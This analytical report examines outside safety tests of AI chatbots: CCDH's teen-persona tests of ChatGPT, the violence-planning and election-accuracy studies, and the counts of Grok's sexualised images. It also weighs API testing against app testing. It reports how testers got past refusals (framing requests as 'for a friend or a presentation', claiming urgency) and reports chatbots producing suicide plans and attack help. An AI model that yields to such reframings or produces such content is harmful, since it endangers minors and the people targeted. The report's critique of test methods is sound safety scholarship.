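### Three invented teenagers

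For *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, registered three ChatGPT accounts in July 2025 as 13-year-olds in the US. One invented teenager was depressed, one was fixated on losing weight, and one was curious about alcohol and drugs. The researchers wrote 20 prompts for each teenager and spent up to two hours per account talking to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. They sometimes accepted the chatbot's suggestions for what to ask next. When it refused a request, they could get round the refusal by saying the request was for a friend or a presentation.

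Two of the accounts got harmful advice within two minutes of signing up, and the third got a dangerously restrictive diet within 20. After 65 minutes, ChatGPT wrote a suicide plan for the depressed girl's account. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and reported that ChatGPT typically gave a warning and then detailed, personalised plans.

The researchers sent each of the 60 prompts to the API 20 times to get a larger sample. They read all 1,200 answers and marked each answer as harmful if it could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour. A second researcher checked the labels, and the two discussed any disagreements with a third. They counted 638 harmful answers, or 53%.

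That percentage doesn't measure how ChatGPT treats teenagers, because API requests aren't made from a 13-year-old's account and the model received the supposed user's age only if the prompt mentioned it. The evidence about teenagers comes from the three recorded accounts, a much smaller test.

The 53% also rests on less evidence than 1,200 independent answers would provide. Only 36 of the 60 prompts produced a harmful answer through the API. Those 36 account for 720 answers, of which 638, or 89%, were harmful, so repeating a prompt usually produced the same verdict. Treating the 60 prompts as the sample, which is closer to the truth, gives a margin of error of at least 11 percentage points either way, compared with about 3 if all 1,200 answers were independent.

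The percentage also depends on the choice of prompts. Some were requests that no chatbot should fulfil for a child, but others asked whether steroids make people taller or which foods relieve stress.

In the app, 45 of the 60 prompts produced a harmful answer, nine more than through the API, even though the researchers sent each prompt to the API 20 times. They suggested that hidden instructions in the app might make the model more compliant. Another possible explanation is that the app's answers came in the middle of long conversations, with a researcher ready to rephrase after a refusal.

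OpenAI's first reply didn't dispute the numbers. It said it was still refining how ChatGPT identifies and responds to sensitive situations, Global News reported.

### GPT-5 against GPT-4o

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT on August 7, a day after *Fake Friend* came out. On October 14, the group published *The Illusion of AI Safety*, which compared GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o. According to Quinn, in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*, the group sent 120 prompts to each model and counted 63 harmful answers from GPT-5 (53%) and 52 from GPT-4o (43%).

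A gap of that size could easily be due to chance. If the models were equally safe and the answers independent, a difference at least this large would occur about 15% of the time. Unless it compared the models prompt by prompt, the group would have needed about 390 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 43% and 53%.

GPT-4o's own score changed by as much between the group's two reports, from 53% in August to 43% in October. Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with the Centre for Countering Digital Hate* (2026), a summary of a briefing the group gave in May 2026, describes the questions as the same both times. But the first test used 60 prompts and the second used 120, so the prompts may have differed, and the versions of GPT-4o may have too. Whatever caused the change, a ten-point gap on this test can't show that another model is ten points worse.

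The scoring may also have put GPT-5 at a disadvantage because OpenAI had trained it to give the most helpful answer it safely could, whereas earlier models were more likely to refuse outright. A refusal is easy to mark as safe, but a partial answer with warnings requires judgement. The group considered many of the warnings token because they appeared right beside the harmful details.

GPT-5 invited the user to continue in 99% of its answers and GPT-4o in 9%, a difference far too large to be chance. The group took this as a sign that OpenAI was trading safety for engagement. But some of GPT-5's offers were for safer content. In a separate test by the group, it gave an extreme diet plan and then offered to write a healthier one. Counting the offers shows how persistent the model was, but judging whether they were safe requires reading them.

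According to Landymore's *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*, OpenAI objected that the researchers had used the API, without ChatGPT's additional safeguards. It also said the results didn't reflect changes it had made in early October. Both points are fair, but the group also had evidence from ChatGPT itself. On September 16, its researchers posed there as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and got harmful answers from GPT-5, sometimes by claiming to be preparing a presentation.

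They then reported the 20 worst answers through OpenAI's form for users in the European Union. The reports were private and appeared to come from an ordinary user. According to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, OpenAI replied once in two weeks, without identifying which report it was answering or saying that it would change anything.

### What prompted OpenAI's protections for teenagers

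OpenAI introduced several protections for teenagers that autumn, while it faced a lawsuit, a federal inquiry and a Senate hearing. The table compares the dates.

| Date | Outside pressure | OpenAI's actions |
|---|---|---|
| August 4, 2025 | | Announced reminders to take breaks and work on detecting distress |
| August 6 | *Fake Friend* published | |
| August 26 | The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died in April, sued OpenAI | Said parental controls were coming |
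| September 2 | | Promised parental controls within a month |
| September 11 | The Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and six other companies to hand over information about chatbots and children | |
| September 16 | Raine's father testified at a Senate hearing | Announced a system to estimate users' ages |
| September 29 | | Released parental controls |
| October 3 | | Updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to distress |
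| October 14 | GPT-5 comparison published | Said it would relax some restrictions for adults |
| January 20, 2026 | | Began rolling out age prediction |

*Fake Friend* criticized ChatGPT for lacking parental controls and effective age checks, and within two months OpenAI had released parental controls and announced a form of age check. The report may have had some influence, but the dates fit the lawsuit and the hearing better. OpenAI announced its plans for parental controls on the day the Raines sued, in a post that referred to recent tragedies involving people in crisis. The Raines asked for such controls in their lawsuit. OpenAI announced age prediction on the day of the hearing.

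Some of the work had also started before OpenAI saw the group's report on August 5. The company had announced its work on detecting distress the day before. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that the company was already developing better tests for emotional distress when it launched GPT-5, and attributes the October update to work with more than 170 mental health experts. The GPT-5 comparison came out after most of these changes, so it can't have caused them.

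The research probably added to the pressure and gave reporters and legislators something concrete to cite, but no particular protection can be attributed to it. It is also unclear how much safer teenagers became. OpenAI says the October update reduced responses that fell short of its own standards by 65% to 80%, but the group doesn't appear to have rerun its prompts on the updated product.

### Ten chatbots and planned violence

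In November and December 2025, the group worked with CNN to test whether chatbots would help plan an attack. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* lists the ten products tested, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and Meta AI. The testers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland and used 18 scenarios, including school shootings and assassinations. Their prompts contained clues to the user's motives, such as racist remarks. A request for a school map is ordinary by itself, so a chatbot could pass only by connecting it to the earlier clues.

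The group published the results in March 2026 as *Killer Apps*. Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped in 100% and Meta AI in 97%, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time, and Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its responses.

Gizmodo thought the findings looked limited in scope and statistical rigour. That is a reasonable criticism of any precise ranking of the ten products, but the gap between the best and worst is too large to blame on a small sample. Unlike *Fake Friend*, the study also tested competitors together. It is harder for a company to argue that nobody could do better when a rival has refused the same requests.

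Meta told CNN that it had made a fix but didn't say what it was. The group doesn't appear to have retested Meta AI. The closest thing to a retest is *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), by researchers at McGill University. They attacked four chatbots in multi-turn conversations covering six kinds of harm in a Canadian online safety bill. Meta AI had the lowest failure rate, 5%, of the consumer products for which they highlighted a figure, because a filter blocked requests before the model could answer.

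The tests that produced the 97% and 5% figures used different requests, and Steel and colleagues counted a failure only when the chatbot produced the harmful content in full, so the lower figure does not establish that Meta's fix worked. Running the original 18 scenarios again, with some new ones, would show whether it did.

### Voting questions before the midterms

The voting test used ordinary questions, with no attempt to trick the chatbot. Dewey Square Group, a consultancy, ran it for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, and NPR reported the results on November 2, 2026, the day before the US midterms. A wrong registration deadline is mainly a factual error, but companies have safeguards against it, such as sending voters to an official source.

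The consultancy tested ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features, AI Mode and AI Overviews. In October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's report. Mistakes in 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

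Error rates varied widely around the average. Claude was wrong one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If every chatbot got the same number of questions, the other four averaged an error rate of about 7%. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

Anthropic objected that part of the research had used the API, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit answered that it had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them similar. Readers cannot check that comparison or Anthropic's claim that the safeguards would have mattered.

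Whether Anthropic's objection holds could depend on when the nonprofit compared the API with the website. Halfway through the month of the test, Anthropic announced that Claude would draw on official voting information from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan nonprofit, as The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reported. A comparison made before that feature arrived couldn't have detected any improvement from it. If the comparison came afterwards and the answers were still comparable, the objection is weak. The published accounts don't give the date of the comparison. NPR's report can't have caused the change, because Anthropic had announced it more than two weeks earlier.

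Microsoft said it had "made improvements" to how Copilot answers election questions. It didn't say what it had changed or when, or whether the test was the reason. Without a repeat of the test, the statement shows little more than that the company felt it had to respond.

NPR also ran its own test of whether five chatbots would recommend candidates in New York races. All five refused at first. After the reporters said they were in a hurry, four gave candidate lists to the invented liberal and conservative voters within two or three prompts. Gemini kept refusing, and none gave a list to the invented independent. OpenAI replied that an experiment designed to elicit a particular response didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT.

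Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) makes a similar point, reporting that requests for whom or what to vote for appeared in about 0.01% of US conversations during one week. This figure measures how often people make such requests, so it can't refute a failure rate, which measures how often chatbots handle them badly.

That week was also in late September, when about 0.51% of US conversations concerned elections or voting, compared with more than 5% on Election Day, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). The same failure rate would therefore have affected many more people in November than the September sample implied. Anthropic also reports that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding in obscure contests, such as judicial races.

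Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that in a May test by a company called Forum AI, nearly 36% of election answers from four chatbots contained a factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The difference between 36% in May and 14% in October doesn't show that chatbots improved, because the tests used different questions, chatbots and definitions of failure. States United's *AI and Elections* does report that accuracy was improving, although ChatGPT and Google's AI still gave incomplete and inconsistent answers.

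### Why an API test can miss the product

Companies have objected for years that tests run through an API don't reflect what the public uses. Before the 2024 US election, journalists at Proof News tested election answers through APIs, and a Meta spokesperson called the analysis "meaningless" because the public didn't use that version of its Llama 2 model. Meta told CBS News that it had sent the same prompts to its consumer chatbot, and that the chatbot mostly directed users to authoritative sources. The journalists had acknowledged the difference, but argued in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* that the API still matters because other companies build apps on it, and voters may use those apps without knowing which model is answering.

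An API test can fail to show how the consumer app behaves. The app may remember earlier conversations, take account of the user's location, route the question to a different model, or apply its own safety filters. Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) describe these problems in *Testing the Black Box*, after trying to study whether chatbots give different health advice to patients with different backgrounds and beliefs. An API request leaves out many of the signals that could cause the advice to differ.

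Testing the app directly brings other problems. Companies don't disclose which signals affect an answer, and a tester can't always reset a session to a clean state. If two invented patients get different advice, the cause could be their profiles, a safety filter or random variation. Single factual questions produced stable answers, and a tendency to flatter emerged only over longer conversations. The models also changed without version numbers that would let someone repeat the test. Gorijavolu and colleagues published a description of these obstacles instead of the study they had planned.

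Testers who use scripts to send prompts to a consumer site at scale typically break its terms of service. The scripts also have to get past rate limits, puzzles meant to exclude bots, and software that recognises unusual devices or traffic. The company may close accounts, block internet addresses or threaten to sue. OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing also applies to tests done by hand. *Fake Friend* reported that OpenAI took no action against the three accounts used in its test, but a small test is less likely to attract attention.

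Typing prompts by hand is still practical for some purposes. At one prompt a minute, a tester could collect 1,200 answers from an app in 20 hours, which is enough to reveal a safeguard that fails often. Tracking small improvements in a safeguard that already works fairly well takes thousands more answers.

Measuring how much the interface matters requires testing both the API and the consumer app, as Steel and colleagues did. They found no consistent gap between the two. ChatGPT failed in 62% of attacks through the API and 38% in the app, while Gemini failed in 62% through the API and 67% in the app. Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, failed in 2% of 60 attacks through the API, and Claude's consumer app was also good at refusing.

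Steel and colleagues couldn't tell how much the added safeguards contributed to ChatGPT's lower rate in the app, because the app also used different models. It mostly used a smaller model than the one they had tested through the API, and sometimes a more powerful one. Still, their results and those of *Fake Friend* are enough to reject the general assumption that API tests exaggerate the danger. A company that makes this objection could settle it by running the published prompts in its app and releasing the answers.

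### How much weight the tests can bear

A single conversation is enough to prove that a safeguard can fail. If ChatGPT writes a suicide plan for an account registered to a 13-year-old, the number of other prompts in the test doesn't matter. A small set of prompts can also reveal a very large difference between companies, but it can't show that one model is ten points worse than another, and it provides almost no evidence of how often real teenagers get such answers.

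Campaign groups also have a stake in their results. The Center for Countering Digital Hate asks readers for donations and lawmakers for regulation. Its GPT-5 report urged EU regulators to intervene, according to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025). Such a group has an incentive to choose prompts that get harmful answers and to count borderline answers as harmful. For *Fake Friend*, the Center reduced the risk of bias by printing all 60 prompts, having a second person check the labels and letting the Associated Press examine the conversations. It could have reduced the risk further by using graders who didn't know which model had written the answers.

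A bigger gap is that neither *Fake Friend* nor the GPT-5 comparison measured how often the chatbot refused harmless requests. Adding 60 similar but innocent questions, such as how to support a friend with an eating disorder, would have taken little extra work.

Campaign groups and journalists can publish quickly, which is an advantage when products change this fast. The researchers tested ChatGPT in July 2025 and published in early August, and OpenAI still replaced the model a day later. A year-long academic study would have described a model that was no longer in use. These testers also examine harms that company bounties mostly ignore. OpenAI's bounties, for example, are unlikely to pay someone for reporting a bad answer to a depressed child.

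Press coverage also prompts companies to respond. Between them, NPR and CNN obtained statements from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, whereas the test persona, a girl in Dublin, received only one unhelpful email. The group's estimate of how many sexualised images Grok produced also drew wide coverage, as has the legal pressure on the group. But follow-up tests seldom get publicity, so a company can announce an improvement and expect few people to check it.

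At the May 2026 briefing, the group said it planned to test the sixth generation of ChatGPT too. Repeating its 60 published prompts would allow a comparison with 2025, but OpenAI has had those prompts for more than a year. The group would learn more by adding unpublished prompts and sending both sets through the app from accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

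## Grok's image safeguards before and after outside research

In late December 2025, users of the social network X flooded Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, with requests to undress people in photographs. They posted the requests publicly to Grok's X account, which replied with the altered pictures. Because the replies were also public, researchers could count what Grok produced in real use, whereas the campaigners who tested ChatGPT had to write their own prompts.

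AI Forensics, a European research group, compared Grok's images from before and after X restricted the feature. The share showing people in very little clothing fell from about half to less than a tenth. Outsiders have rarely measured such a large change in a released product, but X was under pressure from regulators, newspapers and two national bans at the time. Grok's separate website continued to produce far more explicit images.

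### How the images spread

xAI had offered sexual content on purpose. In August 2025 it added a "Spicy Mode" to Grok's website, Grok.com, that could generate full nudity. Requests for Grok's X account to undress people then became more common, especially in December. On December 29, according to The Independent, X offered users a feature for altering real photographs. Two days later Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini.

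Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that the account posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine.

Musk blamed users, saying on January 3 that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. AI Forensics' policy brief *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) answered that the company could have foreseen the misuse, because simple requests had been enough, without a jailbreak. According to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025.

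### Counting the images

AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts asking Grok for images and more than 20,000 images that Grok's account posted between December 25 and January 1, without selecting for any kind of content. It published the results on January 5 in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). People in "minimal attire" appeared in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people presented as women. Public figures appeared in 6%. The researchers used Google's Gemini to judge ages, and it rated people as appearing 18 or younger in 2% of the images. Not all of those young people were scantily dressed, so the 2% isn't an estimate of sexualised images of children.

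Because other people had requested the images, the researchers didn't risk creating illegal ones themselves, although keeping copies can still be a crime.

The 53% figure depends on what users asked for as well as on what Grok refused, so this method doesn't measure the safeguard's failure rate. If twice as many people had asked for landscapes, the share would have fallen even with the same safeguard.

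The Center for Countering Digital Hate, whose tests of ChatGPT had drawn complaints about method, made a separate estimate. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted between December 29 and January 8. It then classified them with the help of AI, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). The Center counted 12,995 sexualised images, 101 of which appeared to show children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduced the counts. Scaling them up to the full 4.62 million images gives

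12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million sexualised images

101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300 sexualised images that appear to show children.

Each image in the sample therefore represents about 231 on X. A different random sample would have given slightly different totals. This hardly affects the estimate for all sexualised images, which has a 95% margin of error of about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children rests on just 101 images, so its range is proportionally much wider, from about 19,000 to 28,000.

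That range covers only the error from random sampling, not mistakes in classifying the images, which would remain even if the Center had examined all 4.6 million. If software wrongly labelled one in 400 of the other images as a sexualised child, it would produce about 50 false alarms, half the number of such images the Center counted. People can remove false alarms by checking every image the software flags, but they won't find the children it missed. They also can't check the age of an invented face, because it has no true age.

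The Center counted an image as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. An ordinary beach picture could meet that definition.

Even a perfect classifier couldn't tell whether the person in a picture had consented to it. SpaceDaily noted that the Center didn't say how many of the images lacked consent. Some users presumably altered photographs of themselves or asked for images of people who don't exist. AI Forensics found that 95% of posts mentioning Grok were replies to someone else's post, which suggests that users often targeted other people's pictures, but doesn't show how many victims there were. Consent doesn't excuse sexual images of children.

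The New York Times made its own estimate from 525,000 images posted between January 1 and 7. One AI model identified images containing women, and another judged whether they were sexual. Reporters then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center's total of 3 million also included men and children and covered two more days. Its figure for women alone was almost 2 million, according to The Independent, which agrees fairly well with the Times's estimate.

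People have since repeated the estimate for children less carefully. Vergnolle writes that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The bottom of the sampling range is lower than that, though the true number could also be higher. The Center was also counting sexualised images of people who looked like children, some of which may not meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse images. Critics of X don't need to exaggerate, because even 19,000 would be appalling.

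### What X changed

X made two main changes. On January 9 (January 8 according to the New York Times), it limited image generation through Grok's X account to paying subscribers. On January 14, it announced a block on edits that put real people in revealing clothes. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that this block applied worldwide, while X blocked newly generated images of the same kind only where they were illegal.

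By then, Wired magazine had worked with AI Forensics to report on Grok's website, and Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, had demanded an explanation from X. The table shows how closely the events followed one another.

| Date in 2026 | Researchers and press | Governments and regulators | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2 | | France opened an investigation | |
| January 5 | AI Forensics published its first count | Ofcom gave X until January 9 to explain itself | |
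| January 7 | Wired and AI Forensics reported explicit images on Grok.com | | |
| January 8 | | The European Commission ordered X to keep its documents on Grok until the end of 2026 | |
| January 9 | | Ofcom's deadline | Limited image generation to subscribers |
| January 12 | | Ofcom opened an investigation; Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok | |
| January 14 | AI Forensics finished its second count | California opened an investigation | Announced blocks on editing real people |
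| January 22 | The Center and the New York Times published their estimates | | |
| January 26 | | The Commission opened an investigation | |

The first change restricted who could make the images without restricting their content. Verified users made 22% of Grok's images on X before January 9 and virtually all of them afterwards. AI Forensics complained that X was making money from the restriction instead of removing the capability. The criticism is fair, but the change did greatly reduce the number of images, and a user who has paid by card is easier to trace than an anonymous one.

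The second change was closer to a real safeguard. After it, Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly stopped responding to requests to put women in bikinis, but still produced pictures of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. X hadn't extended the restrictions to Grok's app or website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

### Whether the safeguard improved

On January 13 and 14, AI Forensics found that fewer than 10% of Grok's images on X showed people in minimal attire. The group had used the same measure two weeks earlier, so its finding is much better evidence than a company's statement that it has fixed a problem.

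It still doesn't show how much of the fall came from the safeguard. The paywall also changed who was using the feature. If paying users had always made fewer sexualised images than everyone else, removing the free users would have reduced the share without any new block. For the paywall alone to explain a fall from 53% to 10%, though, the two groups would have had to be very different. With paying users making 22% of the images, the original share among free users, f, would have to satisfy

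0.22 × 10% + 0.78 × f = 53%,

which gives an f of about 65%. Free users would have had to produce minimal-attire images at more than six times the rate of paying users. That is possible but seems unlikely.

Users may also have asked for fewer such images after two weeks of bad publicity. AI Forensics could have tested this by comparing the share of sexualising requests that Grok fulfilled in each period.

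The fall is also hard to attribute to X's blocks on editing real people, because the second count ended on the day X announced them. X may have switched them on before then, or earlier changes may have caused most of the fall. A count a week later would have been easier to interpret. Still, Conger and colleagues observed that Grok stopped fulfilling requests for bikinis. This is direct evidence that the safeguard changed, since it concerns the same kind of request. The safeguard on X very probably improved.

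There was no comparable improvement on Grok.com. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 Grok conversations, and the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. Some of the people shown appeared to be minors, and the group reported those images to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French organisation that handles reports of child abuse images. Such images were still available on January 20, almost a week after X announced its blocks, though the sample can't show how common they were on the site because most conversations with Grok are private.

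This also makes the fall on X harder to interpret. Some people who could no longer get an image on X may have gone to the website, where they could get a more explicit one. Outsiders can't count those private images, so they don't know how far the total fell. Moving the images out of public view still helped somewhat, because victims were no longer humiliated in replies to their own posts. But it didn't protect people whose former partners made images privately and sent them to friends.

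In February, Reuters reported a different kind of retest, in which its reporters requested images from Grok themselves. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Grok still generated sexualised images even when the user said that the person pictured hadn't consented. The earlier counts couldn't measure consent, but this test showed that Grok could still ignore an explicit lack of it weeks after the company had announced its restrictions.

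### Why X acted

The earlier cases suggested that, to show that disclosure improved a safeguard, researchers need measurements from before and after it, a comparison system, and a record of other pressures. The Grok case has a good first measurement, which AI Forensics finished collecting on January 1, before it published anything and before Ofcom contacted X. The second measurement is also useful, despite its awkward timing.

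It is hard to credit the research with these changes, mainly because X was also under other pressures. The Center's estimate came out on January 22, after both changes, so it can't have caused either. AI Forensics published four days before the paywall, but France had already opened its investigation. X introduced the paywall on the day of Ofcom's deadline, a date reported in Advanced Television's *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*. The blocks on editing images of real people came two days after Malaysia and Indonesia cut off access to Grok.

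X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, but that doesn't explain why it acted in mid-January rather than December. X and xAI didn't respond to the New York Times' request for comment.

The problem was also visible without the research. Victims could see the images under their own posts, and some complained publicly. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, said it had found "criminal imagery" of girls aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok, according to PoliticsHome. AI Forensics and the Center added evidence of scale, which made the complaints hard to dismiss as isolated incidents.

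Nobody measured an unrelated chatbot before and after for comparison, but Grok.com is a rough substitute. The same company controlled the website and the X account, and researchers and Wired had publicly criticised both. The company restricted the account, but the website continued to produce explicit images.

Regulators had much more power over X because the laws they were using in Britain and the EU covered Grok's account there but mostly didn't cover the standalone service. This suggests that publicity worked better when a regulator could act on it, but this is only one pair of products, and they also differed in other ways. Victims, advertisers and politicians could see the images on X, while those on the website were mostly private, and the company wanted to sell the website's adult mode.

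Ofcom has claimed some credit. When asked about Ofcom's progress, its chair, Ian Cheshire, named X as a company that had changed, according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). But he wasn't referring only to Grok, and X had also agreed with Ofcom to review reports of hate and terrorist content faster. Ofcom also has a reason to advertise its successes, because it has been accused of moving slowly.

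Research probably contributed to a campaign that worked on X, but its share of the effect can't be estimated reliably, and the changes might well have come without it. It deserves clearer credit for what happened afterwards, because without the second count and Reuters' test, the public would have had to take X's word for the improvement and might have assumed that it applied to Grok everywhere.

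### The British and European investigations

Ofcom opened its investigation under Britain's Online Safety Act on January 12 to determine whether X had properly assessed the risk of illegal images and done enough to protect users from them. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can also ask a court to block a service in Britain.

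In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. A chatbot that creates an image in a private conversation, without searching the internet, generally isn't subject to the act's rules on illegal content. Ofcom therefore couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images on Grok's standalone service. It could only consider whether xAI was checking the ages of people who used the service for pornography.

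By October, Ofcom had narrowed its investigation into X to concentrate on illegal content. According to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom had found that some accounts whose users hadn't proved they were adults could, in certain circumstances, still reach pornography on X. X changed its systems immediately after Ofcom raised the problem. Ofcom then set aside, without reaching a finding, the part of the case about protecting children from harmful content.

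The age-check problem is a clearer example of cause and effect than the Grok restrictions, though it had no direct connection to the reports about Grok. Ofcom identified a specific fault and told the company privately, and the company fixed it. Ofcom also had legal powers to demand information, which outside researchers don't have.

As of its October 14 update, Ofcom was still gathering evidence on illegal content. It hadn't issued a provisional notice, in which it tells a company that it has reasonable grounds to believe the company broke the law. It planned another update before the end of the year. In February it had promised to treat the case "as a matter of urgency", but warned that such investigations typically take months.

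The European Commission opened its case on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the investigation covers risks such as sexually explicit manipulated images and harm to women. The Commission will also decide whether X should have sent it a special risk assessment before adding Grok's features to the platform.

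X's earlier risk assessments may be hard to defend. Vergnolle studied three of the annual reports and found that none had assessed Grok. One classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". AI Forensics notes that X acknowledged generative AI as a significant source of risk but did not name its own chatbot. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X had no right to leave it out.

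The Commission hadn't reached a decision by December 3, 2026, more than ten months after opening the case. An EU ban on AI tools for "nudifying" people took effect that week. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another law when it could have enforced the existing one more vigorously. That argument is strong for images on X but weaker for Grok's website and apps, which AI Forensics says the Digital Services Act didn't cover in January.

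xAI had signed the safety chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI, which lists child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images among the risks to consider. AI Forensics asked the EU's AI Office to investigate whether xAI had kept that commitment.

### The lawsuit against the Center

Long before the Grok study, in 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over reports that hate speech had increased after Musk bought the company. X claimed that the Center had collected data unlawfully, in breach of X's terms, and had cost it tens of millions of dollars in advertising. The Center said X was trying to silence a critic.

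In March 2024, Judge Charles Breyer dismissed *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*, writing that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X hadn't sued for defamation, which would have required showing that the Center's reports were false. But it wanted the Center to pay for losses from advertisers' reactions to those reports, not from the collection of the data. X appealed, and Conger and colleagues reported in January 2026 that the appeal was still pending.

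The appeal matters for research like the Grok studies, which also depended on collecting many posts from X. The dismissal gives researchers some reassurance, but a group with less money might have given up long before the ruling.

### The visa action against Imran Ahmed

The Center's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, is a British citizen and a permanent resident of the United States. In December 2025 the US government imposed visa bans on Ahmed and four Europeans. It accused them of working to censor speech or to burden American technology companies with unfair regulation. Ahmed sued, and a judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him.

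On September 8, 2026, Judge Loretta Preska dismissed the lawsuit. She thought Ahmed "very well may have valid causes of action" but concluded that a recent appeals court ruling left her without jurisdiction to hear them, according to *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him* (Singh and Raymond, 2026). She kept the order against detention in force for five business days so that Ahmed could appeal.

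According to Preska's order, the government says it must deport Ahmed to protect Americans' freedom of expression. Preska remarked that the Secretary of State had reached this conclusion "without a hint of irony", even though the reason for deporting Ahmed was his lobbying and advocacy. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *We will not be silenced* (2026), Ahmed calls the attempt to deport him punishment for research and advocacy that the First Amendment protects. The Center asked Preska to extend the order.

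The ruling didn't decide which side was right about free speech. In July, a federal judge had blocked the government from enforcing its policy of deporting or denying visas to foreigners who study online disinformation and hate speech. The law in this area is therefore unsettled.

Ahmed's statement lists the Grok estimates among the Center's achievements, but the visa ban can't have been retaliation for them, because the Center published them a month after the ban. Although the ban didn't stop the Center from publishing, the greater risk may be to less prominent people. A foreign doctoral student who depends on a visa could reasonably choose a safer subject than the products of a politically connected company.

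### Access to X's data

The Digital Services Act gives qualifying researchers a right to public data from very large platforms when they study certain risks to people in the EU. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the act. One of the three grounds was that X had obstructed researchers' access to this data, partly through terms of service that barred them from collecting public posts themselves. The other two concerned X's paid verification badges and its archive of advertisements. X challenged the fine in the EU's courts.

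The dispute bore directly on sexualised images. AlgorithmWatch, a European research and campaign group, says X blocked its research on them. *Sexualized images on X*, by its head of technology research, Marsh, argues that the problem extends well beyond Grok, for example to posts advertising the chance to see a neighbour without clothes. A researcher who could examine only Grok's output would miss those posts.

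In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to correct its violations, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). Researchers can judge the plan by whether it lets them repeat studies like January's without risking a lawsuit or relying on a commercial data supplier, as the New York Times did.

Even with full access to X's public posts, researchers couldn't see the images people make in private on Grok's website. Counting those images would require the company to share records of requests and refusals, with users' identities removed, or to let an independent evaluator examine the records.

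## Repeated safeguard tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models by agreement with the companies that make them, so its work is not outside research. It is a useful comparison because AISI's team has attacked the safeguards of one leading model after another, whereas the groups that tested Grok and ChatGPT measured each product once or twice.

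### How long a jailbreak takes

AISI's testers pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak. They score a safeguard by how long an expert takes to find one. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the AISI team's first two years of this work, Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric".

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, contains the main results. The testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system they tried. The table combines the report's figures with approximate ones from Davies's talk and two later results from OpenAI's system cards.

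| System | Kind of misuse | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed system, 2024–25 | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Unnamed system released six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours |
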